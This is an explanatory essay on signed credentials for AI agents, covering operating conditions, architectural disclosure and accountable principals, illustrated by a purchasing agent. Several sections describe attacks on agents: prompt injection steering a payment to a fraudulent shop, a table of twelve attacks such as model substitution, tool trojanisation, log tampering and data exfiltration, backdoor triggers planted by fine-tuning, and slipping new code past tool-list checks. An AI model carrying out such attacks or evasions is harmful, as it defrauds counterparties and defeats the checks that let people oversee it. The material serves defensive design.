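# Credentials for AI agents: operating conditions, disclosure and accountable principals

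## AI agents, principals and digital credentials

An agent credential is a digitally signed set of claims about an AI agent. The agent presents it to the people, services and other agents it deals with, who can check it before going ahead. An AI agent is a system built around one or more AI models that plans and takes actions through tools. It can order goods, send email or move money, whereas a chatbot only returns text. The other party to an agent's action, the counterparty, often cannot tell which agent it is dealing with, what limits it works under, or who will answer for a mistaken order. One proposed remedy is a credential with three groups of claims, covering the conditions under which the agent runs, what it consists of and can do, and the person or organisation accountable for it.

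Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent for purchasing. The agent runs on a commercial AI model, has tools for web browsing, email and payment, and can spend up to €2,000. It starts a second agent, a sub-agent, to compare prices. The purchasing agent orders €1,700 of shelving from a supplier that has never heard of the firm. The supplier wants to be sure that the order is genuine, that the agent has authority to place it and that somebody will pay. The firm's name at the bottom of the order doesn't establish any of this, because any program can type it.

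*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems unique identifiers, much as an aircraft's tail number identifies one particular plane and leads to its maintenance and incident history. Each identifier would come with "attributes", meaning any information useful to the other party, such as the name of the company running the system or a record of past incidents. In one scenario, a user starts an agent to make scam calls, and the agent starts several sub-agents to do the phoning. If each sub-agent passes its ID to the telephone service, and each ID links to the agent that created it, investigators can follow the links back to the user. The paper acknowledges that tracing IP addresses might lead to the same person, only more slowly, and that a scammer could choose a provider without IDs. It recommends limited experimentation, chiefly where agents handle money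 or contact people, and favours keeping services open to agents without IDs.

Two months later, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a credential for people. It lets its holder show an online service that they are a real person without revealing which one, and each issuer gives a person at most one. The paper suggested that people could also use the credential to back their AI assistants. A marketplace would learn that a real person stood behind an assistant, and could suspend that person if the assistant did harm and nobody put it right. It would not learn the person's name, so a victim would not know whom to sue. For some applications, the paper said, "a more comprehensive agent certification framework may be necessary".

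### What an agent consists of

The model is only one part of an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also lists external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Six agencies from five countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, released the document together (CISA, 2026), which gives it some weight as a shared description.

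These parts work in a loop. The surrounding software, which developers often call scaffolding, sends the model the user's instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns text, which may contain a command, such as a web search for steel shelving. The software runs the command, adds the result to what the model already has and calls the model again. A single task may go through this loop several times, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST. For the purchasing agent, the rounds might be a search, a price table from the sub-agent, an email to the supplier and a payment. Memory holds what the agent needs to keep between tasks, such as the delivery address and the name of a supplier that once sent the wrong goods.

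Changing any of these parts can change what the agent does, even if the model stays the same. For example, adding a payment tool lets a system that could only recommend shelving buy it. Text hidden in a web page can also steer the agent off its task without any change to the model or tools, an attack known as prompt injection.

One model also serves many users at once. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent instance as the model and its basic software running for one particular user, with its own interaction history, tools and memory. The paper compares an instance to a process in an operating system, where each run of the same program gets its own number. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that one agent configuration may run as thousands of copies at the same time.

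Some claims in a credential hold for every copy of an AI agent, while others hold for only one. If a software company sells a purchasing agent to a thousand firms, all thousand instances share a model and a set of tools, so one test report could cover them all. But each instance has a different firm behind it and a different memory, and an attacker may have hijacked only one of them. The boundaries of an instance are also partly a matter of convention. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues treat a regenerated answer as the start of a new instance, but tentatively let a saved chat keep its old ID when the user reloads it, because its earlier context and incidents are still relevant to how it will behave.

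### The parties above an agent

Up to four parties develop, run or use an agent. The model developer trains the underlying model. The agent developer builds the software around it and chooses the tools. The deployer runs the finished system for others, and the user gives it tasks. One company often fills several of these roles, as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they offer systems built on their own models, and a user who runs an agent on their own hardware has no separate deployer. Deployers can also form chains, in which one company runs a system for a second, which modifies it and offers it to a third. The 2024 paper left that case for later work, though the purchasing agent is an ordinary example. A model company runs the model, a software company builds the agent on top and hosts it, and the firm's employees type in what they need.

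In law, a principal is someone on whose behalf another acts. AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper, so the supplier cannot collect a debt from the agent. It needs an accountable upstream principal, meaning a person or organisation above the agent that must answer for its actions. For the shelving order, the firm is the obvious candidate, but the employee who typed the request, the manager whose job was to review the agent's orders and the software company that hosts the agent might each bear some responsibility. A credential has to name the accountable principal before anything goes wrong.

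### Hashes, signatures and the checking of a credential

A hash is a short fingerprint of a digital file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, 64 characters in the usual notation. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Comparing hashes is therefore a quick way to check whether a file has changed. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) puts a hash of the agent's list of tools into the agent's certificate. Software recomputes the hash while the agent runs and refuses access if it differs from the one in the certificate, so an agent that has acquired an undisclosed tool loses its access. The hash doesn't cover memories and preferences, because they change in normal use.

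A digital signature shows who vouched for a document and that nobody has altered it since. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software computes a hash of the document and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the document and the key. If someone changes a spending limit in the document from €2,000 to €20,000, the check fails.

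*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general format for signed claims, which the web standards body W3C has adopted as a standard. It works for university degrees and driving licences as well as for software. An issuer makes the claims, a holder keeps the credential, and a verifier checks it. In the shelving order, the purchasing agent is the holder and the supplier is the verifier.

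The issuer first examines the agent and writes down its claims about it. It adds its own name, the credential's start and expiry dates, a public key belonging to the agent and a pointer to a list of withdrawn credentials. It then signs the whole credential and gives it to the agent.

When the agent places its order, it sends the supplier a presentation, a short-lived package that may combine several credentials or leave out claims the supplier does not need to see. The supplier's software checks the signature, using the issuer's public key, and the dates. It then checks the withdrawal list, since the issuer may have revoked the credential early, for instance after a hijacking. In one W3C design, that list is a row of zeros and ones with a position for each credential. The supplier downloads the entire row, so the issuer does not find out which agent the supplier is checking.

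A valid signature does not show that the agent presenting a credential is the agent it describes, because anyone who has copied the file could send it. The supplier therefore sends a random number, called a challenge, which the agent's software signs with the agent's private key. The supplier checks the answer against the public key in the credential. Because the number is new each time, a thief cannot reuse an old answer. Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1*, a W3C draft, compare this check to a police officer matching the photograph on a licence to the driver's face.

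An attacker may alter an ID in transit (tampering), make up an ID and attribute it to a respected author (ID spoofing), or attach a genuine ID to a different agent (instance spoofing), to use the terms from the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues. The issuer's signature prevents the first two attacks and the challenge prevents the third, as long as the keys stay secret. If a future computer broke the issuer's key, an attacker could forge credentials. The W3C draft partly addresses this risk with published lists of compact fingerprints, which a verifier can use to check that the issuer produced a given credential. The challenge shows that the agent's software holds the right key, but not that the software is still the version the issuer examined. Attestation addresses this by providing evidence about the running software, often signed by the hardware.

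The supplier must still decide whether it trusts this issuer on this subject and whether the claims are good enough for the order. Sporny and colleagues call this validation and distinguish it from verification, which establishes only that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer. An authentic statement can be wrong. For example, when *IDs for AI Systems* appeared, OpenAI had released new versions of its GPT-4 model without updating the public document that described it, and a signed link to that document would have passed verification.

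### Identifier, authentication, authorisation and certification

Discussions of agent identity often conflate identifiers, authentication, authorisation and certification. An identifier is a name or number that distinguishes one agent from all others. Authentication is proof, provided through the challenge, that the agent now making contact is the one with that identifier. Authorisation is permission to do something, given by whoever has the right to grant it. Certification is a statement by someone vouching for a fact about the agent.

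The last two, authorisation and certification, are the easiest to mix up. The firm gives authorisation when it allows its agent to spend up to €2,000. An auditor gives certification after testing the payment tool, by signing a claim that it blocks anything above €2,000. An agent can have either without the other, because the firm may authorise an agent that nobody has tested, and a well-tested agent may have no authority to buy shelving.

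Many people give an agent their own password, so the supplier's website registers the employee's login with no sign that software is using it. Others give it an API key, a secret string that opens a service to whoever holds it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, objects to both practices. Shared passwords make it impossible to say who did what, and an API key does not prove identity, because a thief can use it too. The post argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

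"Credential" has two meanings here. Security engineers usually use it to mean a password or key that grants access. In the W3C standard it means a set of claims made by an issuer, and the standard's glossary notes that NIST defines the word differently. An agent credential is a credential in the W3C sense.

In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues instead divide the field by what someone would have to build. Identity binding confirms the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or the agent's actions. The link need not be public; a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when there is a legal claim. Certification covers the means of making, checking and withdrawing claims about an agent, such as which tools it can access, how it handles sensitive information and how much autonomy it has. An agent ID is at minimum a unique identifier for one instance, with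 the certificates and the bound identity attached.

The three-part credential fits this scheme fairly well. Its claims about the principal need identity binding, its claims about conditions and disclosure need certification, and the credential as a whole serves as an agent ID. The scheme has no separate category for authorisation, but its example certificates include the degree of autonomy someone has authorised. This is a little awkward, because an auditor can report a grant of authority but only the firm can make one. The paper also warns that a careless certifier can create false confidence.

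### A sample credential for the purchasing agent

Existing designs each include some of the relevant information. *AgentDID* (2026) uses the W3C format for a credential about an agent's abilities, and its example records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tests of planning and tool use. The certificate in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* gives more detail about how the agent is built, with fields for the model's provider and version, the tools and the identifier of the agent's parent. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, the human principal signs the agent's certificate, which sets an expiry date and a limit on how much the agent may spend on its own. A credential for the purchasing agent could draw on all three designs. The values below are invented.

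| Group | Claim | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Identifier | purchasing-agent:0417 (system, then instance) |
| Header | Issuer and validity | A certification body; 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027 |
| Header | Means of checking | The agent's public key; location of the withdrawal list |
| Conditions | Logging | A record of every tool call, with 12 months' storage |
| Conditions | Permissions | The payment tool blocks any sum above €2,000 |
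| Conditions | Stopping | The firm and the hosting company can each halt the agent |
| Disclosure | Construction | Model name and version; browser, email and payment tools; hash of the tool list; one price-comparison sub-agent |
| Disclosure | Function | Finds, compares and orders goods; no human approval for orders within the limit |
| Principal | Accountable party | The firm, with its company registration number |
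| Principal | Authority | A grant to the agent, signed by the firm, with an expiry date |

Few issuers could honestly sign every row. The firm knows what authority it has granted, the software company knows which model and tools it has installed, and an outside auditor is better placed to vouch for the logging. In practice, the "credential" may therefore be several credentials, which the W3C format allows an agent to combine in one presentation. The sub-agent would need its own credential, linked to the purchasing agent's by a delegation chain, the series of signed grants that pass authority down from the firm.

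The three-part credential is a proposal, and no single standard covers all of it. W3C defines a general format for credentials but leaves their contents open. Anyone may publish a vocabulary for a new type of credential, but two parties can use it only if they agree on what terms such as "can halt the agent" mean. Otsuka and colleagues examined ten protocols, specifications, regulations and guidelines and found that none covers the whole life of an agent's identity. They rated only one as ready for production, and it identifies running software but does not cover what that software is permitted to do.

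NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, the page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project of its cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still listed the status as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the centre's term there for AI.) The concept paper by Booth and colleagues confines the first phase to agents inside an enterprise. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which for a supplier would include a purchasing agent from an unknown firm.

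## Minimum operating conditions

The logging, spending block and stop controls in the sample credential are minimum operating conditions, which must hold while an agent runs for its credential to be valid. If the logging fails, the credential should lapse at that point, even if it has not reached its expiry date.

An operating condition differs from a permission. Suppose a firm authorises an agent to make payments of up to €2,000, but a faulty payment tool would let €20,000 through. The agent's authorisation is still limited to €2,000, but the condition that the tool blocks larger payments is no longer met.

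A capability score records how well an agent did on a set of tasks when it was tested, but even an agent with a perfect score could run without a log.

Meeting the operating conditions does not guarantee safe behaviour. A purchasing agent that meets every condition can still order the wrong shelves. The conditions work much like an operational design domain, a certified set of circumstances within which a system's assurances apply. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is physically able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, though hospital policy bars it from doing so at certain hours. If the robot enters during those hours, the assurances lapse, however well it drives. Similarly, an auditor who tested the purchasing agent with three tools knows little about the same agent with a fourth.

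Here, "operating conditions" means how people have set up the agent and how they supervise it. The term has no settled meaning, and *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), for instance, uses it for the agent's surroundings, such as market conditions and the state of an account.

### Four tests for a condition

A credential could list dozens of conditions, but most would be useless to a supplier, so it should include only those that pass four tests.

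**The condition can be checked.** "The log has no gaps" qualifies, but "the agent is trustworthy" does not, because two honest inspectors could look at the same evidence and disagree.

A minimum operating condition should be one that an agent can fail to meet. "The agent runs on approved infrastructure" doesn't meet this standard if the operator does the approving, because the operator can approve whatever infrastructure it uses.

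Each operating condition should make someone responsible for keeping it, as in "The software company blocks pages on a published list." The condition "No web page the agent visits contains hostile text" doesn't meet this requirement, because it often fails and none of the parties involved can keep it.

**It matters to the counterparty.** The supplier gains nothing from knowing how often the software company tidies its code. Checking takes time and money and sometimes loses counterparties business, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out, and some of them, such as money launderers, would rather not know. People who are not counterparties can also be harmed, such as a pedestrian struck by an AI-operated vehicle. The test should therefore be what a careful counterparty would need to know, with some allowance for outsiders, rather than what counterparties actually request.

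### Four published lists

In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Ziling Zhou proposes three requirements as the "minimum conditions" for a governed system of agents. Capability integrity ties an agent's identity to its model and to every tool it can call, so that any change invalidates the credential until a person or organisation approves the new set-up. Behavioural verifiability means an outsider can confirm that the agent ran the process it declares, for example by running the model again on the same input. Interaction auditability requires tamper-evident records of every exchange between agents, or between an agent and a person, detailed enough to reconstruct events.

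An international scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to a longer list of ten principles. Least privilege limits an agent's access to what its current task needs. Traceable identity lets people tell which agent acted, auditability lets them reconstruct what it did, and legibility lets them understand why. Validated deployment means testing before release, adversarial resilience means withstanding attack, and multi-agent stability means avoiding failures that arise when agents interact. Runtime assurance means that a running agent keeps the properties testers confirmed. Interruptibility lets people stop an agent and reverse its actions, and human oversight means that people make decisions at set points.

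The ten vary in how well they work as operating conditions. Interruptibility passes all four tests: an inspector can press the stop button, the button can fail, somebody has to maintain it, and it matters to outsiders, such as a supplier receiving a hundred duplicate orders. Multi-agent stability is a property of a whole population of agents, so no single deployer can maintain it. Adversarial resilience is a matter of degree. Validated deployment happens before the agent starts work, so it can support a credential but cannot fail later.

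Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, sets out five "Know Your Agent" checks for agents that make payments:

- Identity: who operates the agent, and which legal person stands behind it?
- Capability: what can it do, with which model and tools?
- Authority: what may it do, within what limits and with which counterparties?
- Provenance: which instruction, data and tool calls led to an action?
- Recourse: who can pause the agent, dispute its action or put things right?

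The checks are good questions for a firm to ask, but much of the evidence they require is paperwork, which can be complete even while the agent is misbehaving. Gong therefore adds continuing monitoring.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, begin with an economic dispute. If a customer lets an AI agent use her account on a shopping site, may the site turn the agent away? In their model, the answer depends on a risk threshold. The agent's provider invests an amount *i* in the agent, and the expected harm *K* falls as the investment rises:

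K(i) = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i)

A site may refuse an agent merely for being automated only if the agent's expected harm, K, exceeds a published threshold. The parameter ρ₀ is the expected harm with no investment, and ρ₁ measures how effectively investment reduces it. With the illustrative values ρ₀ = 0.15 and ρ₁ = 2, the threshold that maximises total welfare is 0.0305, and an agent needs to invest about 1.96 to meet it.

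A real certifier would measure K with some error, so it would have to apply a stricter limit to be confident. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005 and the certifier wants 95% confidence, the effective limit falls to about 0.022 and the necessary investment rises to about 2.9. Poor measurement therefore makes certification more expensive even for safe agents.

Nobody can measure K directly in a real agent. For practical use, Zhang and Xu provide a certification table with six headings: data minimisation, limits on system load, authorisation scope, logging, security and incident response, and accountability. The model does not connect these headings to the threshold, so a certifier cannot use it to work out how much a better log lowers K, or whether good logging makes up for weak security. Zhang and Xu also acknowledge that the model's single investment figure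 combines safety work with ordinary product improvements.

The four lists overlap as follows.

| Condition | Zhou's requirements | Singapore principles | Know Your Agent | Certification table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody answers for the agent | A person or organisation heads every chain | Traceable identity | Identity | Accountability |
| Limits on its actions work | Capability integrity | Least privilege | Authority | Authorisation scope, load limits |
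| Records are reliable | Interaction auditability | Auditability | Provenance | Logging |
| People can stop it | Revocation only | Interruptibility | Recourse | Suspension procedures |
| It still matches its declaration | Capability integrity | Runtime assurance | Capability | Not listed |
| Outsiders can verify its computation | Behavioural verifiability | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| People approve certain actions | Only changes to the agent | Human oversight | Escalation rules | Not listed |

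### Zhou's twelve attacks

Zhou makes the strongest claim in any of the lists, that all three requirements must hold together. Zhou bases this on twelve attacks, each matched to the requirement that addresses it.

| Attack | What happens | Requirement that answers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent capability escalation | An agent certified to write and test code acquires a web browser | Capability integrity | Prevented |
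| 2. Model substitution | An attacker swaps in a modified model | Behavioural verifiability | Detected |
| 3. Tool trojanisation | A tool keeps its name and version, but its code changes | Capability integrity | Prevented |
| 4. Phantom delegation | An agent grants a sub-agent more authority than it has itself | Capability integrity | Prevented |
| 5. Chain forgery | An attacker fabricates a chain of certificates | Capability integrity | Prevented |
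| 6. Depth overflow | Agents delegate through more levels than the rules allow | Capability integrity | Prevented |
| 7. Credential collusion | Low-level agents pool credentials to reach restricted resources | Capability integrity | Prevented |
| 8. Evidence tampering | Someone alters the log after an incident | Interaction auditability | Detected |
| 9. Blame shifting | The parties in a chain dispute which agent caused the harm | Behavioural verifiability and interaction auditability | Resolved |
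| 10. Knowledge poisoning | Hostile text in a tool's output corrupts the agent's answer | Interaction auditability | Traced afterwards |
| 11. Cascading hijack | Injected instructions persist through later stages of the work | Interaction auditability | Traced afterwards |
| 12. Output exfiltration | Altered output contains a link that leaks data | Behavioural verifiability | Detected afterwards |

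Removing capability integrity leaves six attacks unaddressed, removing behavioural verifiability leaves three, and removing interaction auditability leaves four. Blame shifting is in both of the last two groups. Together, the three requirements address every attack.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that the three requirements are necessary. Each attack is listed with the requirement that answers it, and each requirement has at least one attack, so any three defences would look indispensable against such a list. Behavioural verifiability would be unnecessary if attacks 2, 9 and 12 were removed. The three requirements together would not be enough if the list included a firm that tells its agent to order goods the firm never means to pay for. Zhou excludes such cases from the threat model by assuming that the people and organisations above the agents are honest.

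The paper has a better argument that doesn't depend on the list. A compromised agent with a genuine certificate could secretly run some other process and sign the result, and both its identity and the record of the exchange would look correct. Zhou staged this attack in a working system built on Claude models, and only a fresh run of the declared model exposed it. Likewise, secure hardware can attest to the running software while the agent picks up a new tool, and an honest agent might leave no records. So none of the three requirements follows from the other two. Whether a system needs all three still depends on which attacks its counterparties have reason to fear.

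The requirements matched to each attack also change within the paper. In the table, catching a substituted model requires behavioural verifiability, but in the working system the ordinary certificate check caught it, because the certificate named one Claude model and the agent was openly using another. A later passage treats blame shifting as solved without behavioural verifiability, and says that attacks 10 and 11 need it after all.

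The results also vary in strength. For nine of the attacks, the evidence in the table comes from automated tests showing that the code rejects the attack as constructed, which falls short of showing that it would resist a determined attacker. Attacks 10 and 11 succeed, and the records only help investigators find out how. That is useful in a dispute, but it comes too late to stop the supplier from shipping the shelves.

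Zhou also describes three levels of governance, and the lowest, meant for low-risk uses, requires only traceability after the event. This is hard to reconcile with setting three minimum conditions for every agent. The evidence better supports requiring capability integrity and reliable records for all agents, and behavioural verifiability only for those whose mistakes would be serious.

### A floor of five conditions

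Five of the conditions in the comparison appear in at least three of the four lists: a party is answerable for the agent, the agent's limits work, its records are reliable, people can stop it, and it still matches its declaration. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all four lists draw on the EU's AI Act and so probably share some of its priorities.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a separate design for agents working across company boundaries, requires that another organisation can verify the agent's identifier without prior contact, that trust does not depend on a common authority, that the model and prompt are open to checking, and that every action is traceable to an identity and a model. Most of this fits the floor. The agent's declaration should also cover its prompt, because standing instructions can change what an agent buys while its model and tools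 stay the same. None of the four requirements deals with stopping an agent. The stop control still belongs in the floor, because without it the firm could watch a runaway agent but not halt it.

For the purchasing agent, the floor might look like this.

| Condition | What must hold | Who keeps it | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable party | The firm exists and its grant to the agent is in force | The firm | The grant has expired |
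| Working limits | The payment tool blocks spending above €2,000, and the sub-agent cannot pay | The software company | A test payment of €2,001 goes through |
| Reliable records | A tamper-evident log covers every tool call for 12 months | The software company | The log has a gap or an altered entry |
| Working stop | The firm and the host can each halt the agent through controls it cannot reach | The firm and the host | The agent keeps ordering during a drill |
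| Current declaration | The model, instructions, tools and sub-agent match the credential | The software company | An undeclared tool appears |

Writing the conditions out this way reveals a gap in the sample credential. A tool that blocks any single payment above €2,000 will still pay for two orders of €1,700. If the firm means €2,000 in total, the tool has to keep a running total, and the credential has to state the period the limit covers.

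The minimum conditions also leave out some safeguards this supplier would like. A stop button does not recall an order already sent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cancellation windows for high-value commitments and explicit approval from the principal before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value deal. It also suggests that agents certify facts such as "sufficient funds" without revealing the balance. If the supplier ships before payment, that certification may be more useful to it than the whole log. The counterparty of an agent that only books meeting rooms would have no use for it, so it belongs among the extra conditions for buying on credit.

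### Hard cases

Suppose a page of shelving reviews contains hidden instructions to buy from a fraudulent shop, and the agent sends the shop €1,900. Every condition still holds: the firm's grant is in force, the payment is within the limit, the log is complete, the stop button works and nobody has changed the model or tools. Gong anticipates this case, noting that an agent can be manipulated and still comply with a narrow rule. This kind of poisoning succeeded in every undefended trial in the data Zhou cites on a research assistant made by NVIDIA.

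The minimum conditions helped somewhat, since the limit capped the loss and investigators will be able to use the log to find the page. "Resists prompt injection" would be hard to check as a sixth condition, because an inspector could report only how many test attacks failed, and the next attacker will try something else. A rule that a person must approve the first payment to any new payee is much easier to check. Gong recommends escalation for new counterparties, which could well have stopped the fraud. It would also have delayed the genuine order if the firm had never bought from that supplier before. The firm would give up some of the autonomy it wanted the agent for, and people who approve many requests a day tend to stop reading them.

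An agent can also stop complying soon after it is certified. Some failures come from changes to the agent itself, such as a new tool. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires a certificate's signature to cover the agent's code, the model version and a formal description of the business it works in, so a change to any of them cancels the certificate. The certificate also expires after a fixed time. The pilot study did not test these design requirements.

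Automatic cancellation works only for changes that somebody can see. With closed-source software, Zhou's hash covers the tool's public description, so the provider could alter the code without changing the hash. Zhou also estimates that an agent with ten tools and weekly updates needs about 520 certificate operations a year. These take little computation, but capability integrity is supposed to involve explicit approval of each change, and few firms will make 520 careful decisions a year about a purchasing agent. Zhou suggests certificates that renew automatically and cover broad categories of tools, which would make the workload manageable but remove part of the human check.

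Other failures occur because circumstances change after an approval. A manager might approve the shelving order at ten o'clock and learn at eleven that the budget has gone. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026) tie each approval to the facts behind it and check those facts again just before the action. When they replayed 42 scripted cases, their system identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It held back 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed never to recheck, so the result shows that approvals can become invalid before the action but gives little indication of how often this happens in practice. A supplier relying on a credential therefore needs to know whether the conditions hold now, which a certificate dated last week cannot show.

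Meeting the minimum conditions can also cost more than the risk they address. Suppose an agent reorders pens, buying 40 boxes a year at €8 each. Certification at €600 a year would not pay for itself, because only €320 a year is at stake. Very little of the €600 would go on computing. In Zhou's working system, the checks added about a hundredth of a second to a task of about a minute. The rest would go on auditors, paperwork and the time of whoever maintains the conditions.

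An exemption for trivial agents would work only if something keeps them trivial. If an agent that buys €8 of pens holds the firm's ordinary card details, a hijacker can spend far more than €8. The exemption therefore depends on one of the minimum conditions, a working limit, and probably on an answerable party too. The number of copies also matters, because ten thousand of these agents making the same mistake on the same morning would be a serious problem for a stationery supplier.

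### One floor or several

A single minimum standard across industries would let counterparties know what "certified" means. A shelving supplier that receives an order from an unknown agent will not read the rules of six industries to find out. Separate standards would also give deployers a reason to describe their agents as belonging to the least demanding category.

But the best argument for uniformity comes from chains of agents. Zhou shows that if one agent in the middle of a chain keeps no record of what it received, nobody can trace the later results back to their origin, even if the agents further down keep good records. Price comparison looks harmless, so a system of separate minimums might well exempt it from keeping tamper-evident logs. But the purchasing agent relies on its price-comparison sub-agent, so the record of a €1,700 purchase would then not show where the price came from.

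The best argument for separate floors is that a single one will be too lax or too strict for nearly every task. Zhang and Xu would ask little of an agent that compares products and much more of one that moves money, manages healthcare or submits legal documents. They would also have certifiers approve each task separately, so approval to compare products wouldn't cover paying for them. In their simulation, certification beats both alternatives (leaving the decision entirely to the platform or entirely to the user) only for thresholds between 0.022 and 0.047. A stricter standard drives agents away from certification, and a laxer one leaves too much risk. When they varied the model's assumptions, 11 of 14 versions showed the best threshold becoming stricter as the underlying risk rose. The simulation's numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible.

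A middle position is to combine a common core of rules with a layer for each field. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* structures an agent's rules this way, and each piece of information keeps a label showing whether it came from the core or the field layer. For credentials, the five conditions could be the core, and the field layer could set how demanding each one is. A pen agent might keep a simple log for a month, while an agent that handles prescriptions keeps a tamper-evident log for years and also undergoes behavioural verification. The supplier would know which five conditions every credential covers, but would still have to read the details of each.

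This arrangement seems the most workable, because objections to a single floor mostly concern its strictness, while objections to separate floors mostly concern conditions being left out. Developers would still have an incentive to choose an easy category. The purchasing agent spends most of its time comparing prices and only a few seconds paying, so its developer could truthfully call it a price-comparison tool. A sensible rule would set the level by the most dangerous tool the agent can reach, including through its sub-agents, even if it rarely uses that tool.

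## Architectural disclosure: what an agent is built from

Architectural disclosure is a statement of the parts that make up an agent: the model, tools, memory, sub-agents and runtime. Anyone who sets an agent's requirements by the most dangerous tool it can reach needs to know which tools it has, and the disclosure provides this information.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching an "agent card" to an agent's identifier. The card would include information about the underlying system, such as its test results, and about the particular copy, such as the goals its user has given it. A service could then reject requests that lacked the guarantees it required. The paper left the card's contents almost entirely open and suggested that different systems might need different levels of detail. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) is more specific. Its agent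 ID names the parties that created and control the agent and includes a hash of the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. Software dependencies and training details are optional.

As with operating conditions, a field is worth including only if a counterparty could use it to make a decision that would otherwise be impossible.

### Eight candidate fields

The model's name and version let the supplier apply what it knows about that model. If one version often misreads pack sizes, a supplier that sees it on an order can ask the firm to confirm the quantity. The name of the model family would not be enough, because many agents share the same family. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The field can be hard to fill in, because nine of those agents let the customer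 choose among models from different providers. A credential for such an agent would have to list every model it might use.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Published tests of the original model may not apply after fine-tuning, and a supplier that knows about the fine-tuning can ask whether they do. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou used fine-tuning to plant hidden triggers in three open models. A supplier told only the name of the original model would have had no sign of them.

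Standing instructions, which developers call the system prompt, set the agent's role and limits before a user types anything. They could show a supplier whether the agent may accept substitute goods, but the full text might also reveal how much the firm is willing to pay. Otsuka and colleagues list a hash of the system prompt among an agent's typical identity documents. The hash does not reveal the text, but if the firm later disputes a substitution and produces its instructions, the supplier can check them against the hash the issuer recorded.

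The tool list is probably the most useful field. A supplier might reserve stock for an agent with a payment tool, but not for one that can only browse. A tool's permissions matter as much as its name. An email tool might only read a shared mailbox, or it might send messages in any employee's name, in which case an email in the finance director's name is no longer good evidence that the director approved an order.

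The supplier needs to know what the agent keeps in memory after the order and who else can read it. A supplier offering a confidential discount could then decide whether to quote it to the agent or send it to a person.

A list of sub-agents shows which other agents will handle the supplier's data. If an unfamiliar program starts requesting prices every few seconds, the supplier can also use the list to check whether the program belongs to a customer before blocking it.

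The runtime is the software and hardware on which the agent runs. If the credential places the agent in a particular company's data centre, the supplier can hold an order that arrives from a home broadband connection. Few developers currently make this check possible. Only seven of the 30 agents in the Index had published stable browser identification strings and address ranges, and six looked to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser.

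Logging is an operating condition, but the disclosure should also describe how the logging works. The log in Zhou's design stores only hashes of messages, and nobody can reconstruct a message from its hash. A supplier that knows this will keep its own copy of the exchange.

### Capabilities and context

Zhou distinguishes an agent's capabilities from its context. Capabilities are the model, the tool definitions and the permissions, which determine which actions are possible and seldom change. Context includes the conversation so far, the user's instructions and stored memories. It determines which of the possible actions the agent takes, and it changes with every message. A change in capabilities should cancel the agent's credential, while a change in context should be logged. If every change cancelled the credential, it would not outlast the next message, but if no change did, an agent could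 acquire any tool and remain credentialed.

A language model receives the description of the payment tool and the user's request as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, without separating them. The distinction exists in the surrounding software, so the check has to take place there.

Checking the agent's program code would not be enough, because many agents find tools while they are running. They often do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. In the Index, 20 of the 30 agents support MCP. Zhou gives the example of BAID, a system that can prove which program an agent is running. BAID does not detect when an agent adds a tool through MCP, because the program stays the same.

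Standing instructions are hard to classify because they seldom change, like a tool list, but influence which actions the agent chooses, like a user's message. Zhou's certificate has no field for them, so a change to them would go unnoticed. Hashing the instructions together with the tool list would make such a change detectable with almost no overhead.

An agent that writes its own tools is a harder case. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a short program to convert dollar prices into euros. If it registers the program as a new tool, the tool list changes and the credential lapses until somebody approves the converter. But if the agent already has a general tool for running code, it can run the same program there without changing the list.

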